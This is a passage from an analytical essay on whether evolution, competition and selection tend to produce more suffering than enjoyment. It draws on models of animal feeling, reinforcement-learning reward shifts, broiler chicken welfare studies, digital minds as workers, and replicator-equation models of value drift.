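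The essay *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* extends the case to lasting moods. Hunger, cold and anxiety all signal that something needs to change, and a body can be in the wrong state in many more ways than in the right one. Prey animals may stay tense when no predator is near because the tension keeps them alert. Some suffering also persists because it doesn't harm reproduction, or because a cure would have too many drawbacks. A host can't groom away an internal parasite, and the parasite often benefits from keeping the host alive. Lasting bliss seems less common, since an animal stuck in it would stop doing what it needs to do to survive.

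These arguments make a tilt toward suffering plausible, but they don't show that most lives contain more suffering than enjoyment. An animal is killed only once but may eat every day for years. A body that can go wrong in many ways may still work well most of the time. The claim about bliss applies only to bliss that nothing can interrupt, because people with unusually cheerful temperaments still eat, work and avoid danger.

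If strong feelings reduce fitness, the balance depends on how quickly the reduction grows as feelings get stronger. Shlegeris imagines that selection sets the neutral point where feelings reduce fitness least in total. For example, an animal might have nine good seasons, each worth 10, and one disastrous season worth 0. In each season, it feels the difference between the season's value and the animal's neutral point.

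If the burden of a feeling is proportional to its strength, the neutral point that minimises the total burden is the median, 10. The animal feels nothing in nine seasons and −10 in the disaster, for an average of −1. If the burden rises with the square of the strength, the neutral point is the mean, 9, and the average feeling is zero. If it rises with the cube, the neutral point is 7.5. The animal then feels +2.5 in each good season and −7.5 in the disaster, for an average of +1.5. The animal would behave the same way in all three cases, but its life would be bad, neutral or good depending on how the burden grows with a feeling's strength, which nobody has measured. Shlegeris calls the exercise "mad speculation".

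### Ng's model of suffering in nature

Ng (1995) argued that total suffering in nature exceeds total enjoyment because most species have far more young than can survive. He called this claim the Buddhist Premise and offered a proof of it, and his paper had seemed to settle the question for wild animals. *How much do wild animals suffer* (Groff, 2019) reports that a good deal of later writing on wild animals relies on that paper, often through several other sources that all cite it.

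In the model, each animal that manages to reproduce enjoys an amount E, and each that fails suffers an amount S. There are n failures for each success. Producing these feelings uses up resources, C_E for each success and C_S for each failure. What motivates an animal is the gap between how success and failure feel, so selection makes E + S as large as it can within a fixed budget for C_E + nC_S. At the best split,

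n × E′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling from one more unit of resources. If the equation didn't hold, moving resources from one feeling to the other would widen the gap at no extra cost. A unit of suffering per failure costs n times as much as a unit of enjoyment per success, because it has to go to n animals.

Ng assumed that pain and pleasure are equally easy to produce and that each further unit of resources adds less feeling than the one before. He concluded that the total suffering of the n animals that fail, nS, must exceed the enjoyment of the one that succeeds, E. Twenty-four years later, he and Groff found that this doesn't follow (*Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng 2019). In their counterexample, feeling is proportional to resources raised to the power of 3/4. This meets both of Ng's assumptions, but E equals n³ times S.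 With ten failures for each success, the successful animal enjoys a thousand times as much as each failure suffers, so total enjoyment is a hundred times total suffering.

The original proof overlooked the strength of an opposing effect. When more animals fail, there are more sufferers, but motivating animals through suffering also takes more resources, so each of them suffers less. Either effect can be larger. If the power is 1/2 instead of 3/4, they cancel and total suffering equals total enjoyment. If it is 1/4, total suffering is about 4.6 times total enjoyment when n is ten. In this family of cases, suffering exceeds enjoyment if doubling the resources behind a feeling multiplies its strength by less than about 1.41. More generally, Groff and Ng show that suffering exceeds enjoyment if the square of the function that turns resources into feeling also has diminishing returns. They know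 of no direct evidence on whether it does.

Groff and Ng also try a logarithmic function, partly because people notice changes in a stimulus in proportion to its size. A person can tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one, but needs a difference of about 10 centimetres when the line is 100 centimetres long. With this function, the balance of enjoyment and suffering depends on the size of the budget. If there are ten failures for each success, the average budget is 1 unit per animal, and feeling equals ln(C + 1), the successful animal enjoys about 2.4 and the ten failures together suffer about 1.0. If the average budget is 3 units, the successful animal enjoys 3.1 and the failures together suffer 7.9. If a larger budget means more intense experience, suffering would be more likely to exceed enjoyment among large or complex minds. Groff and Ng warn that it might not, since a larger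 brain may also need more resources to produce the same feeling.

The correction leaves open whether suffering outweighs enjoyment, but some readers have since used it to argue too confidently for less suffering. They reason that if an animal is almost certain to die young, evolution must have made its death less painful. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* points out that this may be true of adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little need to protect their limbs for later. It is much less plausible for sea turtles. Most hatchlings die, but those that survive may need their limbs for 50 to 80 years, and only survivors pass on their genes. A hatchling that will need pain for decades has to be born able to feel it, so a bird's beak will hurt it as much as it would hurt any other turtle. Groff himself gives arguments of this type "relatively low epistemic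 weight".

In wild animals, selection has produced agony, and it probably made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. We don't know whether it produced more suffering than enjoyment in total, and we are unlikely to find out from better models without measurements of how animals feel.

### Rewards in designed minds

Designers might be able to avoid suffering that evolution couldn't. One reason for hope comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training software by giving it a number, called a reward, after each step. The software learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Rewards that come later usually count for less, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π is its expected total:

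V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Now add the same constant c to every reward. The new value is

V(π) + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = V(π) + c/(1 − γ)

The extra term is the same for every policy, so whichever policy was best before is still best. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an accountant program gets −1 for each step it works and −5 for each step it idles. Working forever has a value of −10, and idling forever has a value of −50. Adding 10 to every reward raises these values to 90 and 50. All the rewards are now positive, but the value of working is still 40 higher than the value of idling.

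If a positive reward felt good and a negative one felt bad, an owner could add 10 to each of the distressed accountants' rewards and get contented ones who did exactly the same work, without losing any customers. This would be a strong objection to the claim that competition could fill the world with misery.

But reward isn't the same as valence, which is how good or bad an experience feels. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert, who imagines shifting all of a robot's feelings upwards until none is negative. If its behaviour stays the same, it still yells and struggles to get help after an injury, and it's hard to believe that the pain has gone. On the functionalist view of the mind, a state is pain because of the job it does in the system, so changing a number without changing anything else leaves the feeling as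 it was. If that's right, the result in the equation shows only that the sign of a number doesn't reveal how the workers feel, and it gives the owner no way to make them happy.

The equation also compares policies that the program has finished learning. While the program is still learning, adding a constant to every reward can matter a good deal. If it starts by assuming every option is worth zero and rewards are always negative, each option it tries will turn out worse than assumed, so it will keep trying new ones. If rewards are always positive, it may stick with the first option it tries.

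In early experiments, rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone, and later studies found the same in people. One explanation is that with two options, a learner told "wrong" can infer which option is right, whereas a learner told "right" may just have guessed correctly. As this explanation would predict, a study with four categories found no difference between the two kinds of feedback. The advantage seems to come from the information in the signal, which a designer could perhaps supply without pain. Bees, though, learn faster from reward and punishment together than from reward alone.

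A more serious limit applies when the program can end the task. If a task lasts T steps, adding c to the reward at each step adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the discounted total. This amount depends on T, so policies that end the task at different times gain different amounts.

This bears on the distressed accountants, who work fast because unfinished tasks bother them. Suppose the reward is −1 for each step until the books are done and 0 after that, with γ still at 0.9. Finishing in two steps is worth −1.9 and finishing in ten is worth about −6.5, so the program hurries. Adding 2 to the reward for each working step changes these values to 1.9 and about 6.5. The program now enjoys its work and prolongs it as long as it can.

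The designer can fix this by also giving the program a single reward of c/(1 − γ), here 20, when it finishes. Finishing in two steps is then worth about 18.1 and finishing in ten about 13.5, which restores the original margin of 4.6 in favour of speed without any negative rewards. But the final reward has to be large, and it grows as the program gives more weight to later rewards. With γ at 0.99, it would have to be 200. If a mind's range of feeling is limited, as Rayo and Becker assume for brains, the designer may not be able to make the reward large enough, and steady discomfort until the job is done would be the easier method.

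The ability to quit matters for the same reason. A worker that can stop existing compares the rest of its life with not existing, so its behaviour gives some evidence of whether its rewards are positive or negative. Without an exit such as Bostrom's escape hatch, owners could set rewards at any level and see no difference in the work.

### Motivation by degrees of wellbeing

David Pearce, a British philosopher, has argued since the 1990s that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world. In his proposal, good and bad news would still feel different, but every feeling would be better than neutral. He keeps these differences because someone who felt equally wonderful about everything would have no reason to step out of the way of a bus. A person who burned her hand would feel less wonderful than before, and that drop would make her pull away.

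The reward equation shows that an arrangement like this is coherent for a simple learner whose task never ends, but it can't show that a mind with the right feelings exists. The best evidence that one does is the variation among people. As Reducing Suffering notes, people with very different normal levels of happiness can hold jobs and take part in society. Likewise, a teacher can get good test results by being entertaining or by threatening to fail students. In both cases the minds work differently in some way, so functionalists can accept that the feelings differ too.

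Severe injury is harder to handle. If Schubert's robot got pleasure from caring for a wounded leg, it would have a reason to get wounded. If it got pleasure from narrowly avoiding injury, it would look for danger. If it were happier the safer it felt, a designer would still have to make sure it didn't neglect an existing injury. Reducing Suffering suggests that any working civilisation will probably need some systems that respond to bad news much as an animal in pain does, but that designers could probably make such responses much rarer.

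The need to save energy may have kept animals near neutral, with excursions in both directions, but that pressure doesn't obviously apply to software. A nerve cell can't fire at a negative rate, so a single group of cells representing both pleasure and pain would have to fire quite fast whenever the animal was at neutral, to leave room to slow down. Two groups, one for each, can both stay nearly silent when nothing much is happening, which saves energy. A computer that stores each reward in 64 bits uses the same memory for −5 as for 5 or 5,000.

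Someone would still have to adopt the proposal, and at subsistence, owners could choose Pearce's minds only if they were at least as productive as the alternatives. Breeders who raised the output of broiler chickens faced similar competition.

Competition might also favour minds with no pleasure or pain. Bostrom suggests that a complex artificial agent might work best if it represented its goals explicitly and chose whatever served them, without anything that corresponded to a good or bad feeling.

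### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same

Everything so far concerns minds whose feelings serve some other purpose. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, asks what would happen if someone built minds for the sake of the feelings themselves. He uses "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for hardware that does the same for pain. A civilisation that spent even a modest share of a galaxy's energy on either would produce so much of it that all animal life would hardly count in the total. For anyone who adds up pleasure and subtracts pain, the value of the future would be roughly

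(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

where H is the pleasure per unit of energy from hedonium and D is the pain per unit of energy from dolorium.

Shulman expects by default that H equals D. He accepts that evolution probably made animals' worst pains stronger than their pleasures, but thinks this is irrelevant to minds that don't have to reproduce. If he is right, even weak benevolence could make the future good on this measure. If 2 per cent of the energy went to hedonium and 1 per cent to dolorium, there would be twice as much pleasure as pain if H equalled D, but 50 per cent more pain than pleasure if D were three times H.

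A commenter on the essay objects that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states might also be more common and easier to reach. Pain also seems easier to cause, since stimulating a nerve in the skin is enough. Shulman replies that evolution tied pain to damage because animals need to avoid damage, and that pain can be triggered so directly because a cut or burn is easy to detect at one spot. An artificial mind needn't copy either feature. This seems to answer the objection well, but it gives no positive reason to expect pain and pleasure to be equal.

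Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question is clear enough to answer. He compares it to asking whether a unit of energy could produce more units of fear or more units of pride. We can't compare those amounts until someone explains what makes a unit of fear the same size as a unit of pride, and he thinks the same may be true of pleasure and pain. He also notes that H and D leave out what it takes to design and build the hardware, so dolorium could be easier to make even if H and D were equal. And since H and D are totals per unit of energy, they could be equal even if the badness of the most intense possible pain far exceeded the goodness of the most intense possible pleasure.

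Even if H equals D, that is little reassurance about a world where competition decides everything. Another commenter on Shulman's essay points out that groups that devoted their resources to hedonium would be outcompeted by groups that devoted them to growth. Dolorium would be rare for the same reason, except where someone used it as a threat, so nearly all minds would be workers.

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that very intense suffering might remain useful in such a world, as it seems to have been for animals. That is possible, but one of the main reasons animals evolved severe pain would be weaker. A deer that dies can have no more offspring, whereas an emulation restored from that morning's copy loses only a day. A whole lineage of copies could still be lost for good if a rival lineage did the same work for less.

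## What selection for output did to farm animals

Industrial farming is the best-documented case of competition and new technology together producing suffering that few people wanted. Shoppers wanted cheap meat and farmers wanted to stay in business, so breeders selected chickens for fast growth, which left a great many birds lame or hungry.

Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data, puts the number of land animals killed for food in 2024 at 87.9 billion, or about 11 per person. That was 1.85 per cent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by only 0.87 per cent. DiGiovanni estimates at least 10 billion a year since 1970, so the number has grown up to ninefold. The great majority are chickens, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. The count excludes the male chicks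 that egg producers kill, and fish, which the United Nations records by weight.

Most meat chickens live about six weeks, so many fewer animals are alive at any one time than die in a year. Green Queen, a food news site, reports an estimate that 74 per cent of farmed land animals, or about 23 billion at any one time, are on factory farms.

### More meat from less feed

Researchers at the University of Alberta measured how breeding had changed broilers, the chickens raised for meat, by raising three strains side by side. One strain had not been selected for production since 1957 and another since 1978, so they represented the broilers of those years. The third was a commercial strain from 2005. The researchers raised 180 chicks of each strain until they were 56 days old, in four pens per strain, all on the same modern feed.

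| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per gram of weight gained, first 42 days | Feed per gram of breast meat, days 22 to 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 g | 28.2 g |
| 1978 | about 1,800 g | 1.90 g | 17.0 g |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 g | 9.4 g |

The 1957 birds spilled a lot of their feed, so the table exaggerates how inefficient their bodies were. A diet designed for modern birds may also have suited the older strains less well. But neither problem could explain a more than fourfold difference in weight, and earlier experiments attributed 85 to 90 per cent of the increase in growth to genetics. Weight at 42 days rose by an average of 3.3 per cent a year for 48 years, and breeders did not turn a healthy bird into an unhealthy one in any single year.

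Feed makes up about two-thirds of the cost of producing a chicken. By the figures in the table, a farmer who went back to the 1978 strain would need about 13 per cent more feed per kilogram of bird, which would raise the cost per kilogram by about 9 per cent. Each barn would also produce less than half as much meat in eight weeks. Past profits might not cover the difference, because much of the saving had gone to shoppers as competition held prices down. Between 1960 and 2004, American poultry prices rose at half the rate of other consumer prices.

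A breeding company that put welfare first would face the same problem one step earlier in the supply chain. If its chicks had sounder legs but grew more slowly, farmers would buy from a rival unless their own customers paid extra. Some shoppers do, but they can't tell from the meat whether the bird could walk.

### Lame birds and hungry parents

*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) describes a British government survey in which trained vets watched about 51,000 birds walk. The birds came from 176 flocks and were 40 days old on average, a few days from slaughter. The vets scored each bird from 0, for a normal walk, to 5, for a bird that couldn't stand. They gave 27.6 per cent of the birds a score of 3 or worse, and 3.3 per cent a score of 4 or 5. The true figures were probably higher, since farms had already killed some of the lamest birds and two large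 companies had declined to take part. Experiments with painkillers suggest that birds scoring 3 or more can be in pain.

Most of the conditions associated with better walking in chickens also slowed growth. For example, flocks given an extra hour of darkness each day walked slightly better, probably because chickens eat little in the dark. Knowles and colleagues expected the most helpful changes to reduce production too.

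The producers nevertheless differed a great deal. At the first visit, 8.5 per cent of one company's birds scored 3 or worse, compared with between about 23 and 30 per cent at the other four. That company was competing in the same market and had stayed in business, so competition didn't force every producer down to the same level of lameness, even if it limited how much each could spend on avoiding it.

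The survey is old, but *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* (Lisiecka, Kościów and Łukasiewicz Mierzejewska, 2026) still describes leg disorders as a serious problem. It attributes them not only to growth but also to infection, diet and lack of exercise. Some of these causes are hard to separate from growth, because a heavy bird moves less and its bones develop less well as a result.

The parents of broilers carry the genes for a huge appetite and fast growth, but they have to live for 60 to 70 weeks instead of six to eight, according to *The effect of feed and water provision strategies on broiler breeder pullet*. If they ate as much as they wanted, they would become obese and often infertile, so farmers ration their food, in some cases feeding them only every other day.

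Dixon, Brocklehurst and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour*, put the ration at about a third of what the birds would choose to eat, and describe them as chronically hungry. During rearing, the ration can be as low as 20 to 25 per cent, according to *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*. Hunger is hard to measure because the sight and smell of food can make a bird want it more. So Dixon and colleagues tested whether birds would cross a strip of water to reach a platform covered in wood shavings, with no food on it. The rationed birds crossed the water to forage there.

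This hunger gets worse as breeding for growth succeeds. Broilers can grow faster every year, but *Effect of early photostimulation at 15-weeks of age and everyday spin feeding* notes that the recommended weights for their parents have stayed the same. Farmers therefore have to keep the parents further and further below the weight they would naturally reach. The hunger is an unintended result of selecting for the appetite that makes the offspring profitable.

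None of these studies adds up a bird's good and bad experiences over its whole life. The case that suffering outweighs the good seems strongest for the breeding birds, which are hungry for much of a fairly long life. It is weaker for a broiler that walks normally until slaughter, though a crowded barn can harm it in many other ways.

It is also debatable how much of this is due to competition. Governments could have banned the fastest-growing breeds, but most haven't tried. Many voters dislike what happens on factory farms but don't care enough to pay more for meat. Farming is therefore a mixed example of Assadi's evolutionary future, because a single farmer can't easily change course under competition, but much of countries' failure to act comes from indifference.

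### Selecting hens by the cage

Selection for output can also make animals' lives better. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes an experiment on laying hens that began in 1982. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs may end up choosing aggressive ones. Suppose a hen who pecks her neighbours gets more food and lays 20 extra eggs a year, while her injured neighbours together lay 60 fewer. A breeder comparing individual hens would favour her, although her pecking lowers the cage's total by 40 eggs.

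Muir housed hens with the same father in the same cage and kept or rejected each family for breeding as a group. Because the hens in a cage were related, breeding from a group that did well was likely to pass on whatever had made its hens get along.

Between the second and sixth generations, the share of hens dying in a year fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent. Eggs per hen, counting hens that died, rose from 91 to 237 because the average hen survived for 348 days instead of 169, and her chance of laying an egg on each day she was alive rose from 52 to 68 per cent. Longer survival contributed more to the increase, and most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

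Muir kept unselected hens for comparison, one to a cage, and 9.1 per cent of them died, about the same as among the selected hens in shared cages. Because the unselected hens lived alone, we can't tell how many of them would have died in shared cages by the sixth generation, and some of the fall in deaths may have come from better conditions. Muir suggests that this kind of breeding may make beak-trimming unnecessary.

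Geneticists have a standard formula for what happens to one trait when breeders select for another. For a welfare trait W and output Y, the change in W per generation is

ΔW = i × h_Y × h_W × r

measured in standard deviations, a unit for how much animals typically differ from the average. Here i is larger the more strictly breeders choose the parents, and h_Y and h_W are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, meaning the share of the differences between animals that comes from their genes. The genetic correlation r is positive if the genes that raise output also tend to raise welfare, and negative if they tend to lower it. Since the other terms are all positive, r alone decides whether welfare rises or falls.

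If i = 1.4, r = −0.3, and the heritabilities are 0.3 for growth and 0.2 for walking ability, walking ability falls by about 0.1 standard deviations per generation. If these values stayed the same for 20 generations, it would fall by about two standard deviations, and a bird that walked as well as the original average would be among the best 2 or 3 per cent of the final generation. The values are illustrative, though Lisiecka and colleagues cite heritabilities of 0.14 to 0.24 for walking ability and a moderately unfavourable correlation with body weight.

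Selection improves welfare when the output being selected for depends on welfare. Muir's hens did better because he counted the eggs from a whole cage rather than from each hen. Genes for bullying can raise a hen's own egg count, but they lower the cage's total.

A breeder can also select for welfare directly. Lisiecka and colleagues describe commercial broiler lines in which several measures of leg health improved substantially over 25 years of selection, despite the unfavourable correlation with weight. Leg health has some commercial value, since a lame bird may not reach its food. But a company that selects for leg health only for profit will stop when further improvement would lose more in sales than it saves. Muir's method protects only the parts of welfare that affect egg numbers. A hen that survives and lays well may still be frustrated by having no room to move.

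### Reforms that change the price of cruelty

People have also changed conditions by law. In 1999 the European Union passed a ban on barren battery cages that took effect in 2012, although farmers could still use larger cages with perches and nests. In 2018 California voters passed Proposition 12, which bans businesses in the state from selling eggs from caged hens. The US Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to the law in 2023. By 2024 roughly two-fifths of laying hens in the United States and three-fifths of those in the European Union lived outside cages.

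These laws work because they apply to a farmer's competitors too. A farmer who gives up cages alone loses customers to the others, but if all of them have to give up cages, none gains an advantage by using them. The Californian rule covers every egg sold in the state, wherever the hen lives. The European rule covers only farms within the Union, so importers can still undercut those farms with eggs from caged hens elsewhere.

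Progress has been slower for meat chickens (broilers), which make up most of the animals killed. Changing the breed would help them most directly. According to *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*, slower-growing breeds could also reduce or remove the need to ration their parents' feed. But these birds cost more to raise, and cage laws don't help broilers, which already live loose in barns. The number of animals killed also keeps rising. People can resist competitive pressure, but so far they have done so late and for a minority of the animals.

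A cheaper product might do more than any law to end factory farming. DiGiovanni notes that meat and eggs grown without animals could eliminate the demand for farmed ones, in which case the competition that helped create factory farming would also help end it.

### Digital minds as livestock

DiGiovanni suggests that owners could come to treat digital minds in a similar way. A civilisation spread across many stars would need a vast amount of computing and might force astronomical numbers of digital minds to do it. He compares this to slavery, where most slaveholders weren't trying to cause suffering, apart from punishments, but permitted a great deal of it because they gave the people they enslaved too little moral weight. He thinks it is unclear how hard it would be to design workers that suffer little or not at all. He doesn't expect an s-risk from this source by default if it is easy, but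 some owners may not bother if it is hard.

The other use he discusses is research, for which scientists might simulate whole worlds in enough detail that the creatures in them could feel. For example, a civilisation that wanted to know what kinds of aliens it might meet could simulate the evolution of life many times, with countless generations of animals starving and eating one another. Simpler simulations, with no one in them to suffer, might answer many questions just as well. But if the answer depended on the detail, removing the suffering could make the results inaccurate.

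That makes simulation harder to reform than digital labour. An owner of digital workers would want them to be happier if that made them more productive, but a researcher who wants an accurate copy of a harsh world has a reason to keep the harshness.

The comparison with farming holds best where owners select for output and don't have to bear the consequences of the suffering they cause. Chickens changed quickly because they breed young and have many offspring, and software can be copied far faster than chickens can breed. Knowles and colleagues report that most of the world's broilers come from two international breeding companies, and the supply of digital workers might be similarly concentrated. If so, one bad design could reach billions of minds, though a regulator would also have only a few firms to watch.

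The comparison is imperfect, partly because a worker's mood may affect its work much more than a chicken's mood affects its meat. Bostrom points out that the most productive mood might be eagerness or anxiety, so this difference could help or harm the workers.

Owners could also edit digital minds, whereas chicken breeders can only choose among the birds they have and need many generations to change them. Even so, one strain of blind chickens seems to mind crowding less than other chickens do. The blog post *The Future of Human Evolution, The Modern Chicken Evolution* (2019) quotes the philosopher Paul Thompson, who says that if only each bird's welfare matters, farmers should perhaps switch to blind chickens, but that nearly everyone he asks finds the idea horrendous. The post also describes proposals for headless hens kept alive by machines, and compares them to Bostrom's economy of mindless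 workers.

Edits like these could be very good news for someone whose main concern is suffering. If a worker's distress didn't increase its output, an owner could remove it once and copy the improved version everywhere. But the owner would need some reason to look for the distress, and removing only the signs of it might be cheaper.

Digital minds might be able to tell people how they feel, whereas chickens have to be tested, for example by seeing whether they will cross a strip of water to get food. But owners can also select workers for what they say. If customers dislike complaints, owners will make more copies of the workers that don't complain, and after enough rounds nearly all of them will say they are content, whether or not they are. Their reports would be better evidence if nobody had selected or trained them for what they said about themselves.

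Even honest reports might not be enough. Enslaved people could describe their suffering perfectly well, and many did, but slavery lasted for centuries.

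## How competition selects among values

Slavery ended partly because enough powerful people came to care about those it harmed. If such concern disappeared, as it can, owners of digital minds would limit suffering only where it hurt their business. So what the powerful want in the far future matters, as well as what their workers feel.

### Selection, chance and reflection

Value drift is change over time in the aims of a society's powerful members. For example, five members of a ten-person council might care about animals. If they spend their money on animals while their rivals spend theirs on campaigning, they will win fewer elections, and after a few decades nobody on the council may care about animals. This is drift by selection, and it is also value erosion, because competition penalised the value until it disappeared.

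Now suppose that caring about animals makes no difference to elections, and that each new member copies the values of a randomly chosen member of the previous council. Chance alone will eventually give all ten members the same view, after about a dozen terms on average. A council of 1,000 would take about 1,400 terms, so chance matters most when few people hold power.

Members can also change their minds through reflection, for instance because they learn that fish feel pain or notice that two of their principles conflict.

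Someone who cares about animals could welcome reflection even if it led people to views she rejects today, provided she would accept their reasoning if she followed it. Chance is less attractive because, although it doesn't change the expected number of council members who share her view, it eventually gives an evenly split council entirely to one side, with each side equally likely to win. She could welcome selection only where whatever helps a value spread also makes it worth having. Honesty might be an example, if honest traders find more partners.

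In practice it is hard to tell which process is at work, because conspiracy theories, like good arguments, can spread by convincing people.

### The replicator equation

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models selection among values with the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to group i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast that share is changing. The group's propagation rate, fᵢ, is how fast its numbers grow, whether through children, copies or converts. The average rate, f̄, weights each group's rate by its share:

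f̄ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …

A group's share rises while its growth rate is above the average and falls while it is below. Because the bracket is multiplied by xᵢ, a tiny group gains share slowly at first, however fast it is growing. The average rises as faster groups spread, so a group can gain share for a while and then lose it, even though its own rate never changes.

If two groups have constant rates f₁ and f₂, the ratio of the first group's share to the second's is multiplied by e^((f₁ − f₂)t) after time t. Suppose 1 per cent of people care about the long run and have a rate of 1.1, while everyone else has a rate of 1. The first group reaches 5 per cent after about 16.5 units of time. Crawford gives 7 units, which seems to be a mistake. His figures for a rate of 1.5 are right, with the group passing 10 per cent within 5 units and reaching 60 per cent at about 10. He leaves open whether a unit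 is a year or a decade.

Because fᵢ can include converts, the equation works the same way whether people adopted a value after careful thought or were frightened into it. Anyone deciding whether to welcome the change would need to know which happened.

### Why selection may favour patience

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist later known for his work on AI safety, argued in 2013 that altruists needn't lose out under competition. He thinks the many people who expect only self-interest to survive are drawing the wrong lesson from animals. A mouse can't plan for its distant descendants, so it evolved desires for food, safety and sex, which lead to descendants without any planning.

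A being that can plan doesn't need those desires. If it cares what the world will be like in a thousand years, for whatever reason, it will try to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking everything. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will therefore act, at first, much like someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself.

On this view, selection favours patience. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 5 per cent a year. One spends 4 per cent of its fortune each year, so the fortune grows by 1 per cent, and the other spends 1 per cent, so its fortune grows by 4 per cent. After a century, the family that spends less owns about 95 per cent of their combined wealth, whether it is saving for a hospital or a monument to its founder.

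Christiano thinks one reason patient values don't already dominate is that people can't pass on their values reliably. Children form their own, and a foundation that has to keep hiring drifts back towards the outlook of the people it can recruit. Machines that could build successors with exactly the values they chose would have much less of this problem.

Once short-term wants lose their influence, he expects people's considered moral views to matter much more. He guesses that if people bargained successfully, a world shaped by a mixture of humanity's long-term aims would be worse by his standards than one run on his values, but by a factor of about 10 rather than 1,000. He also suspects that altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of resources, because people pursuing their own interests have little reason to create large numbers of happy lives.

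The argument works only while an altruist can use the same methods as her rivals without giving up what she values. She can save money without hurting anyone, but if distress makes accountants more productive, the owner of an accounting firm who plans to get rich now and do good later must either cause suffering in the meantime or grow more slowly. She must also start doing good at some point, and then she falls behind anyone who keeps reinvesting, as settlers in space would if they stopped to build something worthwhile.

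### Patient fanatics

Crawford grants, for the sake of argument, that people who care about the long run will gain influence, but they needn't be kind. Religious and political fanatics also have a vision of how the world should be, and many would take any chance to bring it about.

He divides the population into three groups. Patient altruists begin with 1 per cent of the population and a rate of 1.5, fanatics with 0.2 per cent and a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. Solving the replicator equation gives these shares:

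| Time | Patient altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 88.9% |
| 8 | 19.9% | 44.0% | 36.1% |
| 12 | 11.7% | 85.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.1% |

The altruists outnumber the fanatics until about t = 5.4, and their share peaks at 20.1 per cent at about t = 8.4. By then the fanatics make up half the population and have raised the average rate to 1.5, which is the altruists' rate. By about t = 21 the altruists are back to 1 per cent. Christiano's claim about patience holds in this example, because the impatient majority almost disappears, but the altruists hardly benefit.

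Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to stay ahead of the altruists forever. He also shows that altruists can win even if some fanatical group is always growing faster. Suppose altruists start with a 5 per cent share and a growth rate of 1.5, and ten fanatical groups split the rest. The fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2, and each has a rate of 0.8 while it waits. Over ten steps each fanatical group averages only 0.92, and the altruists' share rises to about 95 per cent.

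Nobody knows which example is closer to the truth. Altruism may be more appealing in peaceful and prosperous times, but fear and the need to belong help fanatics in a crisis, as they helped the Nazis in the 1930s. A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Altruists may reason better and find allies more easily, but fanatics are more willing to seize power by force and silence anyone who disagrees.

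Altruists may also hesitate to take drastic and irreversible steps. They have good reason to hesitate if they know how much is at stake and that they could be wrong about both the facts and morality. People who care only about the near future may take such steps anyway, for instance by reshaping a country's institutions to suit themselves.

Crawford concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good. This seems right, because it depends on growth rates that nobody can estimate far in advance. Even if fanatics controlled the future, it might not be full of suffering, since some would build prisons but others might be content to build a vast number of temples.

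### Descendants who want descendants

Hanson expects selection to go further than Christiano does. In *On Evolved Values* he describes human desires as a mess of poorly understood habits that evolved because they led our ancestors to have more descendants than their rivals. With enough further evolution, he predicts, our descendants will simply know that they value having more descendants. This clear goal would help them decide what to do in unfamiliar surroundings, where old habits might fail.

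Hanson thinks this would be true of both biological and artificial descendants, under almost any political system. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who gained influence over the government. He thinks selection can also work against ordinary altruism. Someone who builds a useful bridge helps civilisation now, but if she has fewer descendants as a result, fewer people in later generations will be inclined to build bridges.

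The only way out he sees is for a strong government to stop or greatly slow the changes that drive selection. He thinks the drawbacks are too great, because a civilisation that clung to its old values might slowly decay, and the policy would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. He allows that there may be stable arrangements in which reproducing as much as possible also serves other values, though these could be hard to maintain and might themselves drift.

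Hanson and Christiano predict similar behaviour but different motives. A being that wants happy people in a million years and one that wants descendants in a million years would both gather resources now. As long as they act alike, selection can't favour either, so it gives no reason to expect reproduction to replace every other goal. Their behaviour diverges when the altruist begins to spend those resources. On both accounts, concern for others is most vulnerable when it uses up resources today, as most efforts to prevent suffering during competition do.

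In later essays Hanson worries that selection on culture is currently too weak. He argues that the world once had many separate cultures, and that those with harmful habits tended to die out or lose to their neighbours. Since then, cultures have merged into a few large ones, peace and wealth have let them survive their mistakes, and norms have changed faster. He calls the result cultural drift and considers falling birth rates a leading symptom. He expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to replace the mainstream eventually.

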